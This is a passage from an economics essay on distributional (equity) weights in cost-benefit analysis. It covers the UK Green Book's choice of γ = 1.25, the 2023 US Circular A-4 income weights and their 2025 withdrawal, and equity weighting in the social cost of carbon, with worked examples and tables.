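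A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that all the methods share one value, but this does not show that they do, especially with so few estimates. The main reason to doubt the pooled figure is that estimates based on taxes, saving and insurance may measure different things. The first interval is narrow because it reflects only sampling error and leaves out this possibility.

### How the review reached 1.25

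Freeman and Groom accept that the British data favour a value near 1.5 and conclude that 1 is at the low end of the plausible range. They do not recommend 1.5, because several of the estimates behind it describe private choices about risk or saving, and they give most weight to collective decisions such as taxes, reported wellbeing and informed judgement.

Expert judgement supports a lower γ. Among economists surveyed by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, the median and most common answer was 1, although some higher answers raised the mean to 1.35. Frikk Nesje and colleagues asked philosophers to choose γ and a rate of impatience for use in a model of climate change and the economy. The median choice of γ was 1.25, with a rate of impatience close to zero.

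The review's own survey of officials, academics and others had a median of 1 overall and 1.4 among respondents classed as experts. Values in the written comments ranged from about 0.8 to 1.5. One respondent called the parameter "a rather arbitrary number" and wanted to leave it at 1, partly because another value would make the discounting formula more cumbersome. So some of the support for 1 is based on convenience rather than evidence about marginal utility.

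Freeman and Groom also consider decisions on foreign aid, which can imply values of γ below 1. They use such international evidence only as a check, which seems right. A country may give little aid because its voters care less about foreigners than about each other. That preference gives foreigners a low sector weight in the welfare sum, and an analyst who assumes equal weights will mistake it for a low γ.

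Wolfgang Buchholz and Jan Schumacher make a more theoretical argument, based on fairness between generations. In their growth model, all generations share the effects of a change in productivity only if γ is above 1. They also test whether one generation would envy another after allowing for differences in productivity. One version of this test supports a γ of 1 and another supports 2. Freeman and Groom mention these results as support for moving above 1, but the results could equally support a value well above 1.25.

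The review recommends 1.25 and gives a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. Freeman and Groom describe the figure as a deliberate social calibration rather than deriving it from a formula, and they check it against the leaky bucket. Their ranking of the evidence could justify a somewhat higher figure. The recent tax estimate and the wellbeing estimate, which they trust more than the estimates from saving and insurance, average 1.42. Only the surveys, whose results differ from one another, bring the figure down to 1.25.

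For a group at half the median income, raising the curvature parameter from 1.25 to 1.42 would increase the weight from 2.38 to 2.68. An analyst could report both, but the review calls for a single official parameter value so that departments cannot reach different verdicts by choosing different values.

Using 1.25 for income groups as well as for discounting is a separate decision. Freeman and Groom say that aversion to inequality between people and aversion to inequality between dates are different concepts. They recommend one number for simplicity, and do not claim to have found that people judge both kinds of inequality alike.

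A common value of γ links two aims that some people would rather keep separate. Raising γ helps poor regions today, but it also lowers the weight on future generations if economists expect them to be richer. At 1.5 per cent growth, average consumption is 56 per cent higher after 30 years, and this growth alone reduces the value of a pound received then to 64 pence at γ = 1 and 57 pence at γ = 1.25.

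Other changes offset this effect in the review's discount rate. Raising γ to 1.25 at the old growth forecast would have increased the wealth effect from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. Freeman and Groom also cut the forecast from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, which lowers the wealth effect to 1.875 per cent. They then add 0.5 per cent for impatience and subtract 0.5 per cent for the chance of an economic disaster. After comparing the result with bond yields, surveys and foreign practice, they round it to 2 per cent and add 1 per cent for the risk of a typical project. They recommend a rate of 3 per cent for the first 30 years.

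### One weight for an unequal group

Even with the right γ, a single weight can be wrong for a group whose members have different incomes. Suppose person k in the group consumes c_k and receives b_k pounds from a project, and let R be the reference income. The weighted benefit is the sum of (R/c_k)^γ · b_k over everyone in the group. An analyst who knows only the total benefit needs the weight that would give the same answer:

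group weight = Σ (R/c_k)^γ b_k / Σ b_k

This is an average of the individual weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the money they receive. Two projects in the same town can therefore need different weights.

Take a town where a third of the people have £12,000 a year, a third £24,000 and a third £48,000. If the national median is also £24,000, the Green Book formula gives the town a weight of 1 for every project. At γ = 1.3 the individual weights are 2.46, 1 and 0.41, so the correct weight is:

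- 2.46 if only the poorest third benefits
- 1.29 if everyone receives the same amount
- 0.87 if people benefit in proportion to their incomes
- 0.41 if only the richest third benefits

A free clinic might be close to the second case, and faster trains for commuters closer to the last.

Freeman and Groom simulated a national income distribution to find out how large the errors might be in Britain. They assumed that income was lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and matched the distribution to the official median of about £36,700 and a Gini coefficient of 32.9 per cent. They divided the simulated population into fifths, gave everyone within a fifth the same benefit, and calculated the weights at γ = 1.3.

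| Fifth of the population | Exact weight (national mean as reference) | National mean / group median | National median / group median (Green Book) | National mean / group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 4.08 | 3.44 | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Second | 1.93 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 1.90 |
| Middle | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Richest | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

For the poorest fifth, the exact weight is 4.08, which is 50 per cent higher than the Green Book's 2.72. Using the national mean instead of the national median as the reference income raises the weight by 26 per cent, to 3.44. Averaging the individual weights within the group, instead of calculating one weight from the middle person's income, raises it by another 19 per cent, to 4.08.

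The mean is about 1.2 times the median in this distribution, and 1.2^1.3 is about 1.26, so using the mean as the reference instead of the median raises every group's weight by the same 26 per cent. This change cannot alter which of two policies ranks higher if the analyst weights all the gains and losses at a given date. The averaging error can alter the ranking because it differs between groups. It is 19 per cent for the poorest fifth and close to zero for the middle three. For the richest fifth it runs in the opposite direction, making the median-based weight slightly too high. The exact weights value a pound for the poorest fifth at 9.1 times a pound for the richest, while the Green Book's weights put it at 7.4 times.

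The reference income does matter if the analyst weights the benefits but not the cost to taxpayers. This values each pound of tax as if it came from someone on the reference income. In the simulated distribution, a tax proportional to income has an average weight of 1.07 when the reference is the mean and 0.85 when it is the median. With the median as reference, unweighted costs are therefore too high relative to weighted benefits, and good projects for poor groups may be rejected.

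These choices can matter as much as γ. As γ rises from 1 to 1.5, the review's plausible range, the Green Book formula's weight for the poorest fifth rises from 2.16 to 3.17. This 47 per cent increase is slightly smaller than the gap between the Green Book weight and the exact one at γ = 1.3. However, γ still matters more than these choices for the value of a pound to the poorest fifth relative to the richest.

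Freeman and Groom want analysts to use individual weights when they know who receives the money. When they don't, the review recommends dividing national mean income by the group's mean income and raising the result to the power 1.25. For the poorest fifth, this gives a weight of 3.43, compared with 2.72 in the Green Book. The increase comes from the new formula, since the lower γ alone would have reduced the weight to 2.62.

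The simulation gives only limited support for using the group's mean. When the national mean is the reference, weights based on the group's mean are closer to the exact weight than those based on its median in the poorest fifth, but the median is at least as accurate in the other four. The stronger reason for using the mean is consistency with the discount rate, which also refers to mean consumption.

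The problem is larger for whole regions, because a region contains nearly the full range of incomes. If a region's incomes are distributed exactly like the country's, the recommended formula gives it a weight of 1. But if a project gives everyone there the same benefit, the correct weight at γ = 1.3 is 1.72, the average of the five exact weights in the table. If a second project benefits people in proportion to their incomes, its correct weight is 1.07. The first project is worth 60 per cent more than the second for the same total benefit, but both get the same regional weight. This difference is nearly as large as the difference in weight between the two regions in the transport example, where one had 1.5 times the median income of the other, so who benefits within a region can matter as much as which region it is.

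The simulated distribution is also smoother than real data, in which a few very low recorded incomes could dominate an average of individual weights, as they probably did in the international comparison by Gaspar and colleagues.

### Regions that fall behind

A region's weight should also change if its income grows at a different rate from the country's. Freeman and Groom illustrate this with an area where incomes grow by 0.7 per cent a year while national mean consumption grows by 2 per cent. At γ = 1.25, the area's weight should be about 60 per cent higher after 30 years than at the start. Fixing the weight in the first year would undervalue a railway or hospital there whose benefits arrive over decades. If a region catches up with the rest of the country, its weight should fall.

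The Treasury could get the same result by giving the area its own discount rate, lower by 1.25 × 1.3, or about 1.6 percentage points. Freeman and Groom advise against this because different rates for different places would be confusing and one national rate is easier to apply consistently. They prefer to make the adjustment in the weights, though they admit that the government would first need a practical way to forecast regional incomes. These forecasts may be the weakest part of the scheme, since an error of half a percentage point in the area's growth rate changes its weight after 30 years by about a fifth.

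Departments do not use even the simple weights consistently. The review therefore recommends that every appraisal report the unweighted total, and also a weighted total whenever the proposal affects rich and poor people or places very differently.

### What the Treasury has accepted

On 4 September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would lower the discount rate, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). On 28 October it published its response to the review, as EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reported, and updated the Green Book. John Healey, by then Chancellor, confirmed in the Budget statement that the headline rate would fall from 3.5 to 3 per cent. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman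 works.

It is less clear whether the Treasury has adopted 1.25 for the weights between income groups. The HM Treasury notice of the October update mentions only changes to discounting. The new rate does not settle the question either, because the Treasury could have reached it with the old γ. Lowering the growth forecast to 1.5 per cent and leaving everything else in the old formula alone gives

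0.5% + 1.0 × 1.5% + 1.0% = 3.0%

which is the same rate that Freeman and Groom reached with a γ of 1.25.

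## The US regulatory weights of 2023 and their withdrawal

The United States adopted almost the same formula as the Green Book in November 2023 and dropped it fifteen months later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that reviews major federal regulations, publishes a guide called Circular A-4 on how agencies should compare the costs and benefits of a new rule. The 2003 edition had no income weights. Under the edition that OMB issued on 9 November 2023, an agency could multiply each income group's gains and losses by

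(group median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

which means a γ of 1.4. A group at half the median had a weight of 2.64, and a group at twice the median had a weight of 0.38.

Agencies did not have to use the weights, and the curvature value of 1.4 was a default. OMB's *Circular A-94* (2023), a companion guide for public spending with the same formula, let each agency decide whether to apply weights and whether to present the weighted total as its main estimate or as a supplement.

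OMB settled on 1.4 after considering six lines of evidence, including surveys of what people on different incomes would pay to reduce their risk of dying. It also looked at a meta-analysis by the economists Daniel Acland and David Greenberg, but set aside its estimate of 1.6 because the data contained 75 duplicate estimates. OMB did not explain how it combined the six lines. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University and one of eight outside reviewers of the draft, objects that nobody else can reproduce the number. The lack of explanation was also a legal risk, since a federal appeals court had once struck down an energy regulation because OMB had not explained the discount rate behind it. Freeman and Groom's 1.25 for Britain is also a judgement, but readers can see the estimates behind it.

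*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, instructed the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The rescission took place on 12 February, the date the White House list of OMB memoranda gives for the memorandum that carried out the instruction, though published accounts differ on whether the withdrawal came in January or February. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, revoked the companion guide on 8 April.

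The revised circular had applied to proposed rules since 1 March 2024, but to most final rules only since 1 January 2025, according to LUMSA's *U.S. Final Circular A-4* (2023). Agencies therefore had about six weeks to use the weights in an ordinary final rule.

### Protecting houses

Viscusi shows how strong the weights are with an example in which every household owns a house worth one year of its income, median household income is $75,000, and households on the median income pay for any protection. The values in the table are calculated from the formula.

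| Household income | Weight | Weighted value of the house | Lowest unweighted benefit-cost ratio that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $116,400 | 0.21 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | $88,200 | 0.57 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | $75,000 | 1.00 |
| $100,000 | 0.67 | $66,800 | 1.50 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $50,700 | 3.9 |
| $400,000 | 0.10 | $38,400 | 10.4 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $26,600 | 37.6 |

A flood wall that cost $100 million and saved a thousand of the $25,000 houses would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the houses are worth $25 million in total. With weights, the benefit is $116 million, and the wall would pass.

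Viscusi finds this absurd, because cash would be better for everyone. Instead of spending $116,400 to save a $25,000 house, the people who pay could give its owner $70,700. Both sides would then be $45,700 better off than if the house were saved.

The example is a good argument for cash, but the weights do not rule cash out. The wall delivers 25 cents of benefit per dollar spent, a 75 per cent leak in the terms of Okun's leaky bucket. OMB suggested counting 25 cents of economic damage for each dollar raised in tax, so a cash transfer delivers about 80 cents per dollar of total cost. An analyst who applies the weights to both options will choose cash, and will choose the wall only if the alternative is to do nothing.

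The values in the table's third column fall as income rises, so the million-dollar house counts for less than a quarter as much as the $25,000 one. This is because γ is above 1, so losing the same percentage of income counts for more in a poorer household. At γ = 1, every house in the table would count as $75,000.

The same property explains another of Viscusi's examples, in which a $50,000 house and a $400,000 house stand on the same block and each has a 1 per cent chance of destruction. The expected losses are $500 and $4,000, or $882 and $384 after weighting. The weighted average is $633 per house, compared with $882 if both houses were worth $50,000. If protection costs $700 per house, the poorer owner gets it with a poor neighbour but not with a rich one, an awkward result for a policy meant to help poor people. But without weights, the average is $2,250 on the mixed block and $500 on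 the poor one, so the poorer owner gets protection only with a rich neighbour. At γ = 1 both expected losses count as $750, and the neighbour's income makes no difference.

Viscusi's weights are also somewhat more extreme than the ones agencies would have used, because the $75,000 median is income before tax. The companion circular defined income as what remains after taxes and transfers, which is distributed more equally.

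### Valuing the risk of death

Lower risks of death make up most of the measured benefits of federal regulation. Agencies value them by looking at small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year for $1,200 in pay, they receive $12 million in total, and on average one of them dies. Economists call this $12 million the value of a statistical life. Agencies use the same value for everybody, rich or poor.

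OMB's draft did not exempt the value of preventing a death from the weights. Preventing one death among people with household incomes of $25,000 would have counted as $55.9 million, and among people with $1 million as only $320,000. A $50 million safety programme that prevents one death in the poorer group would fail a cost-benefit test at the unweighted value of $12 million but pass at $55.9 million. In the richer group, the same programme would have to prevent more than 150 deaths to pass with the weights.

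In the final circular OMB told agencies not to weight the uniform value, on the grounds that it already contained the weights. The reasoning is easiest to follow in symbols. Let V be the value of a statistical life at the median income m, and suppose that the amount people would pay for their own safety rises with income y, so that their own value is V·(y/m)^η. Multiplying by the distributional weight gives

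V · (y/m)^η · (y/m)^(−γ) = V · (y/m)^(η−γ)

If η equals γ, every life counts as V, because the higher amounts that rich people would pay exactly offset their lower weights. If η is smaller than γ, the weighted value is higher for the poor. The table gives weighted values in millions of dollars at γ = 1.4, with V at $12 million.

| Household income | η = 0 (same value for all) | η = 0.6 | η = 1.0 | η = 1.4 |
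|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 55.9 | 28.9 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| $75,000 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| $200,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 |
| $400,000 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 12.0 |

OMB's exemption of lives from weighting is correct only in the last column. Viscusi's review of the labour-market evidence finds that most estimates of η are between about 0.5 and 0.7. A few are 1.4 or more, and agencies often use 1.0 when they update the value for economic growth. If η is 0.6, OMB's formula implies that preventing a death among people on $25,000 should count as $28.9 million, more than twice the uniform value. In that case, either OMB's curvature parameter of 1.4 was too high or OMB should have weighted lives too.

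A simple model of these choices points towards the first explanation. If death counts as zero utility, a person will pay u(y)/u′(y) per unit of risk. The income elasticity of that ratio is γ + y·u′(y)/u(y), which is greater than γ whenever life is worth living, so in this model an η of 0.6 implies a γ below 0.6. The model leaves out savings, insurance and concern for one's family, so I would not take 0.6 as an estimate of γ, but an η of 0.6 is still hard to reconcile with a γ of 1.4.

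Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, concludes that a uniform value gives disadvantaged groups a premium even without weights. Viscusi calculates that at η = 1 the average value is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay for their own safety, and 1.4 times at the 25th percentile.

A uniform value for reducing the risk of death benefits lower-income workers only if somebody else pays for the safety. Suppose a rule cuts each worker's annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and costs $1,000 per worker, which employers recover through lower wages. At the uniform value the benefit is $1,200 per worker, so the rule passes. But at η = 1, workers with household incomes of $50,000 value the reduction at $800 and would rather keep their wages. OMB's approach would have protected them from the rule, because it raises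 the weighted cost to $1,764 and leaves the benefit at $1,200.

### Regulations, taxes and compensation

Many economists who accept that a dollar is worth more to a poor person still want regulators to ignore this. They argue that taxes and transfers redistribute at lower cost. Suppose a rule costs each rich person $100 and gives each of an equal number of poor people a benefit worth $70. The rule narrows the gap between them by $170. A tax of $85 on each rich person, paid to the poor, narrows the gap by the same amount and leaves each person $15 better off than under the rule.

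*Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* (Hemel 2024) explains why redistributing through regulation usually weakens incentives to work, as taxes do. If a rule gives people smaller net benefits as their incomes rise, earning more becomes less rewarding. People work a little less and pay less tax, and the lost revenue is a cost to society, which economists call deadweight loss. The exception is a rule whose benefits depend on a trait that people cannot change by earning less. For example, tall people earn more on average, so a rule that let airlines put seats closer together would favour people with lower incomes without discouraging work, because people cannot change their height by working less.

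The tax argument depends on Congress making the transfer. An agency cannot raise income tax, and if the only choice is between the rule and no rule, the cheaper tax transfer does not help the poor. The Kaldor-Hicks compensation test has the same weakness when nobody pays the compensation. Its defenders can reply that the gains and losses will even out over hundreds of regulations. This is plausible when the losses fall on different people each time, but less so for the poor, who can offer little money for any benefit and so count for less in one decision after another.

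Hemel argues that an agency which counts the benefits of redistribution must also count its deadweight loss, but takes no side on whether agencies should use weights. OMB's circular did not mention this loss. The omission was also a legal weakness, because courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. Hemel proposes using a standard tool from tax economics, the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage fall in taxable income when the share people keep of an extra dollar falls by 1 per cent.

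Suppose half of a million people earn $40,000 and half earn $120,000. A rule gives $40 to each person in the first group and costs each person in the second $40. The difference in income is $80,000 and the difference in net benefit is $80, so the rule acts like an extra tax of 0.1 per cent on earnings. The calculation then has four steps, here with a tax rate of 30 per cent and an elasticity of 0.4:

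- The share that people keep of an extra dollar falls from 70 to 69.9 cents, or by 0.14 per cent.
- Taxable income falls by 0.4 times as much, or 0.057 per cent. On total earnings of $80 billion this is $46 million.
- The government loses 30 per cent of that in revenue, about $13.7 million.
- If everyone bears an equal share of the lost revenue, each person loses $13.70.

At γ = 1.4, a dollar to the richer group adds as much to social welfare as 21 cents to the poorer group. Measured in dollars to the poorer group, the transfer is worth $15.7 million and the lost revenue costs $8.3 million, so deadweight loss removes about half of the gain. If γ is below 0.65, the rule lowers welfare.

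The elasticity is the least certain input. Workers notice their tax rate, but few will know how the benefits of an air-quality rule vary with income, so they may respond less to the rule than to a tax. Hemel accepts that analysts would have to work out how the two responses compare. Analysts would also have to decide who bears the lost revenue. If the richer group paid all of it, the cost in this example would be only $2.9 million.

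### Whose judgement do the weights express?

Viscusi objects more broadly that the weights expressed the values of the Biden administration and not those of American society. President Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households with incomes below $400,000, yet the formula counted a dollar to a household at that threshold as less than 10 cents. Viscusi asks why a government that valued these households' dollars so little would not tax them far more heavily. One answer is that high taxes discourage work, so a government can value a rich household's dollar at 10 cents and still tax away much less than the whole dollar. But Congress debates and votes on tax rates, while few people outside the profession would have noticed an exponent in a footnote.

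Cordes (2026), another of the draft's reviewers, objects in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that a weighted total mixes two questions, whether a rule makes the country richer and whether it distributes the gains well. Cordes would leave the weighting to elected decision-makers, or at least show the unweighted result first. Blomquist would also allow weighted totals only as a supplement. Reporting both totals, as the British review recommends, would meet most of this concern. The 2023 guidance did not guarantee this, since an agency could make the weighted figure its main estimate.

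An unweighted sum still makes a judgement, because it counts every dollar equally and so gives more influence to people with more dollars. *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* describes such a sum, taken as a measure of welfare, as biased against the poor. The size of the bias depends on γ. If the true γ is 1.4, counting all dollars equally amounts to giving a person on $400,000 a sector weight 10.4 times that of a person on $75,000. Someone who wants to know only whether total income rises can use the unweighted sum without making this judgement, but needs another reason to approve a rule that raises it.

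Viscusi and Cordes also doubt that one utility function fits everyone. As in the example of Jim and Sue, people's choices do not reveal the scale of their utility, so anyone's true function could be b·u(c) with any positive b. This is correct, but it does not favour unweighted sums, which treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone. At γ = 1.4, that would require b to rise with income in exactly the proportion that cancels the weights. If b varies independently of income, the differences largely average out across large groups and the weights remain about right. The objection is most serious where b might rise with income, for example if people who get more out of money work harder to earn it.

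### Applying the weights in practice

In a letter to OMB, former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and editors of its journal raised a more practical objection, that most agencies lack the experience and tools for weighting. Acland (2025) replies in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, drawing on work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024 that helped produce the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, for a proposed rule on testing talc-containing cosmetics for asbestos.

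Acland's method does not require anyone to know what a rule is worth to each household. The analyst takes survey data on people like those affected and finds a quantity p_i that should be proportional to the effect on person i, such as ounces of talc products bought. The weight for the whole group is then the average of individual weights w_i that Freeman and Groom recommend, with p_i in place of the money each person receives:

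Σ w_i p_i / Σ p_i

The unknown cost per ounce appears in both sums and cancels. The analyst then multiplies the agency's existing total by this figure.

Acland also caps individual weights at 5 and 0.2, so that effects on the very poor do not outweigh all others. With a γ of 1.4, the caps apply below about $14,000 and above about $140,000 of income, after taxes and transfers and adjusted for household size. Outside this range utility is in effect linear, so a dollar counts the same for someone on $5,000 as for someone on $14,000. Acland admits that the cut-offs are arbitrary, but defends them on the grounds that economists know little about marginal utility at such incomes.

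For three proposed rules, the results often differed from what Acland had expected. A rule to protect workers from heat had benefits of $9.2 billion and costs of $7.8 billion. Exposed workers turned out not to be especially poor (a weight of 1.019), and the people who bear the costs were not especially rich (0.938), so weighting raised the benefit-cost ratio only from 1.18 to 1.29.

Weights still matter under the talc rule, even though the same consumers receive the benefits and pay higher prices, because the households that bear the heaviest costs are poorer than those that receive the largest benefits. The weights are 1.957 for costs and 1.397 for benefits. A benefit of $10 million and a cost of $9 million would become $14.0 million and $17.6 million, so weighting would turn approval into rejection. Viscusi nonetheless expected the 2023 revisions as a whole to make rules easier to pass.

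The costs to firms in the talc analysis had a weight of 1.032, even though shareholders are mostly well off. Non-profit organisations hold almost 40 per cent of American shares, and Acland assumes that their work benefits the whole population equally, which gives their losses a weight of 2.044. Losses to household shareholders have a weight of 0.447. If university endowments mainly benefit people who go on to earn high incomes, the weight for non-profits is too high.

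The third rule would raise pay for teachers in Head Start, the federal programme for young children from poor families. The teachers gain $1.18 billion and taxpayers lose $1.89 billion. Many of the teachers live with higher earners, so their weight is only 0.713, compared with 0.509 for taxpayers. Acland reports that the rule breaks even after weighting, with a benefit of $0.98 billion and a cost of $0.96 billion. But 0.713 times $1.18 billion is $0.84 billion, which is $120 million less than the weighted cost. Acland's higher figure may include other staff, for whom he calculated a separate weight.

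Neither version counts any benefit to the children, because the agency did not estimate one and researchers disagree about whether better-paid teachers improve results. The children's households have a weight of about 4.2. On the lower figure for teachers, the rule would need to bring those households $29 million in benefits to pass with weights, and $710 million to pass without them.

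## The social cost of carbon across rich and poor countries

The weights in the 2023 American circular would have mattered a great deal for climate policy, because most of the people harmed by emissions live outside the United States and are poorer than Americans. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A measure that avoids a tonne for less than this amount passes a cost-benefit test. In December 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the figure at $190, more than three times the previous official estimate, largely because it lowered the discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent.

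Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Ohio also does damage in Niger, and the damage continues for generations. The sectors in the welfare sum are therefore countries, each counted once for every future year.

### One parameter with three jobs

Let D_it be the damage in dollars that the extra tonne does in country i in year t, and let c_it be consumption per person there. Each dollar of damage lowers welfare in proportion to c_it^(−γ). Most models also apply a rate of impatience ρ, which gives later utility less weight simply because it comes later. Dividing by the marginal utility of someone who has a reference income R today turns the total back into money:

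social cost of carbon = Σ_t Σ_i (R/c_it)^γ · D_it / (1+ρ)^t

Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, separate the weight in this formula into two parts:

(R/c_it)^γ = (R/c_i0)^γ × (c_i0/c_it)^γ

The first part is the country's distributional weight today, which climate economists usually call an equity weight. The second part compares the country's people in year t with the same country's people now. If their consumption grows at a rate g, then c_it = c_i0(1+g)^t, and the second part combines with impatience to give

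1 / [(1+g)^(γt) · (1+ρ)^t] ≈ 1 / (1 + ρ + γg)^t

The approximation is close when the rates are small, and it is exact if growth and discounting are continuous. Future damage therefore loses value at the rate

r = ρ + γg

This is the Ramsey formula, named after Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928. The Treasury's wealth effect is the formula's γg term.

Small differences in r have large effects over a century. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used a γ of 1 and an impatience rate of 0.1 per cent, which allowed only for the chance that humanity dies out. William Nordhaus, the American economist who built the best-known climate-economy models, argued that the discount rate should match the returns people earn in markets, and later used a γ of 1.45 and an impatience rate of 1.5 per cent. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year,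 Stern's values give a discount rate of 2.1 per cent and Nordhaus's give 4.4 per cent. Damage of $100 a hundred years from now counts as $12.50 today at Stern's rate and $1.35 at Nordhaus's. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, name the discount rate as the main reason Stern's and Nordhaus's estimates differed.

The same γ also sets the attitude to risk. Nobody knows how rich a country will be in 2100, so the analyst has to average (R/c_it)^γ over the possibilities. Suppose consumption is equally likely to double or stay the same. At γ = 1, a dollar of later damage has an average weight of 0.75, compared with 0.67 if consumption were certain to rise by half. At γ = 2, the weights are 0.63 and 0.44. Uncertainty about growth makes future damage count for more, and a higher γ strengthens the effect. Martin Weitzman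 showed in 2009 that the average can even be infinite if very bad outcomes are likely enough, because marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Many studies avoid the problem by averaging consumption over possible futures before applying the utility function. This removes risk from the calculation but leaves γ in the discount rate.

### Why the estimate falls and then rises

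Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated how the circular's formula would change the social cost of carbon. They used the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), which produces an estimate of $185 on its own and is one of the three models behind the EPA's $190. Each country received a single weight, its income divided by American income, all raised to the power −γ. They then divided the weighted estimate by an unweighted one with the same γ and the same impatience, so the ratio shows only the effect of weighting between countries. The last column of the table gives the income at which a single country would have a weight equal to each ratio.

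| γ | Weighted estimate as a multiple of the unweighted one | Income with the same weight (United States = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 25 |
| 1.4 | nearly 8 | 23 |
| 1.5 | about 10 | 22 |
| 2 | more than 25 | 20 |

The multiples are large because the median American is richer than about 90 per cent of the world's people. When a regulation affects only Americans, half have weights above 1 and half below, and much of the effect cancels. The same reference income gives nearly everyone in the world a weight above 1. The last column falls because a higher γ moves the average towards the poorest countries, so the multiple grows faster than it would for a single country with a fixed income.

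At γ = 1.4, the weighted estimate is more than $1,300 per tonne with impatience of 0.1 per cent, and $400 with 1.5 per cent. Weighting multiplies the estimate by nearly eight, and this factor is almost the same in both cases. Weighting therefore has a much larger effect than lowering the discount rate, which had received far more public attention.

Prest and colleagues find that as γ increases from zero, the weighted estimate in dollars first falls and then rises. They attribute the fall to the discounting of richer future societies and the rise to the weight on poor countries.

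The formula makes the reason clear. Each dollar of damage has the weight (R/c_it)^γ. If the people harmed will be richer than today's typical American, R/c_it is below 1 and raising γ shrinks the weight. If they will still be poorer, the ratio is above 1 and raising γ increases it. Suppose a tonne does $50 of damage to people four times as rich as today's Americans and $10 of damage to people a quarter as rich, and ignore impatience:

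- At γ = 0 the total is 50 + 10 = $60.
- At γ = 0.5 it is 25 + 20 = $45.
- At γ = 1 it is 12.5 + 40 = $52.50.
- At γ = 2 it is 3.1 + 160 = $163.

As long as no country gains from warming, the curve can change direction at most once, because it is a sum of exponential functions of γ and is therefore convex. The total is also $52.50 at γ = 0.16, so two analysts can agree on a carbon price even though one is mainly worried about people who will be rich and the other about people who will still be poor.

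Weighting whole countries ignores the inequality inside them, and Prest and colleagues expect finer weights to raise the estimate further. Whether they do depends on who within a country suffers the damage. Anthoff and Emmerling derive a condition for lognormally distributed incomes. If damage rises by e per cent when a person's income is 1 per cent higher, allowing for inequality raises the estimate when γ + 1 exceeds 2e. In a country with a Gini coefficient of 0.4, at γ = 1.4, allowing for inequality multiplies the value of the damage by 2.5 if everyone loses the same number of dollars, but adds 17 per cent if everyone loses the same percentage of income. With equal percentage losses and γ = 1, it adds nothing, because a 1 per cent loss then counts the same for everybody.

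All these estimates count harm to foreigners. The first Trump administration counted only domestic harm. Prest and colleagues note that leaving foreigners out can change the estimate by an order of magnitude, and that whether to count a foreigner's dollar equally or weight it by income can matter about as much.

### Whose dollars?

The $1,300 figure values a dollar at what it is worth to a typical American. Germany's environment agency also uses equity weights but takes German income as its reference. *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change* (Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol, 2009) found that estimates of the social cost of carbon differ by two orders of magnitude depending on which region is the reference.

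The choice of reference income does not affect the verdict if the analyst weights costs and benefits in the same way. Changing the reference income from R to R′ multiplies every cost and benefit weight by (R′/R)^γ, so the ratio of benefits to costs stays the same.

If γ = 1.4 and the reference is the income of a country with a third of American income, the $1,300 becomes $279. Suppose Americans could avoid a tonne at a cost of $500. With the poorer country's reference, a dollar paid by an American has a weight of 0.21, so the $500 becomes $107. The benefit is 2.6 times the cost with either reference, so the measure passes the cost-benefit test.

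If people in the poorer country pay the $500, the measure fails under both references. Their cost counts as $2,328 against $1,300 of avoided damage with the American reference, and as $500 against $279 with their own. A tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but the amount worth paying to prevent it depends on who pays, so it is a mistake to compare the American figure of $1,300 with an unweighted cost that falls on people elsewhere.

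### Negishi weights

Some climate models calculate the best path of emissions for several regions at once. If such a model maximises the unweighted sum of utilities and can move resources between regions, its solution cuts emissions and also transfers money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, as a planner dividing a fixed total would.

The usual way to prevent this comes from a theorem that the Japanese economist Takashi Negishi published in 1960. It states that a competitive market equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility at that equilibrium. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, describes how climate modellers apply it:

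- They first run the model without weights and without any trade or transfers between regions.
- For each region and each year, they calculate the marginal utility of consumption and take its inverse as the region's weight.
- They run the model again with these weights fixed.

With CRRA utility, the Negishi weight is proportional to c^γ. A region's marginal social weight per person is then c^γ · c^(−γ) = 1 for any γ. An extra dollar adds the same amount to welfare in Switzerland as in Mozambique, so transferring money between them does not raise total welfare in the model. The curvature parameter still affects discounting and risk, but it does not affect comparisons between countries within a single year.

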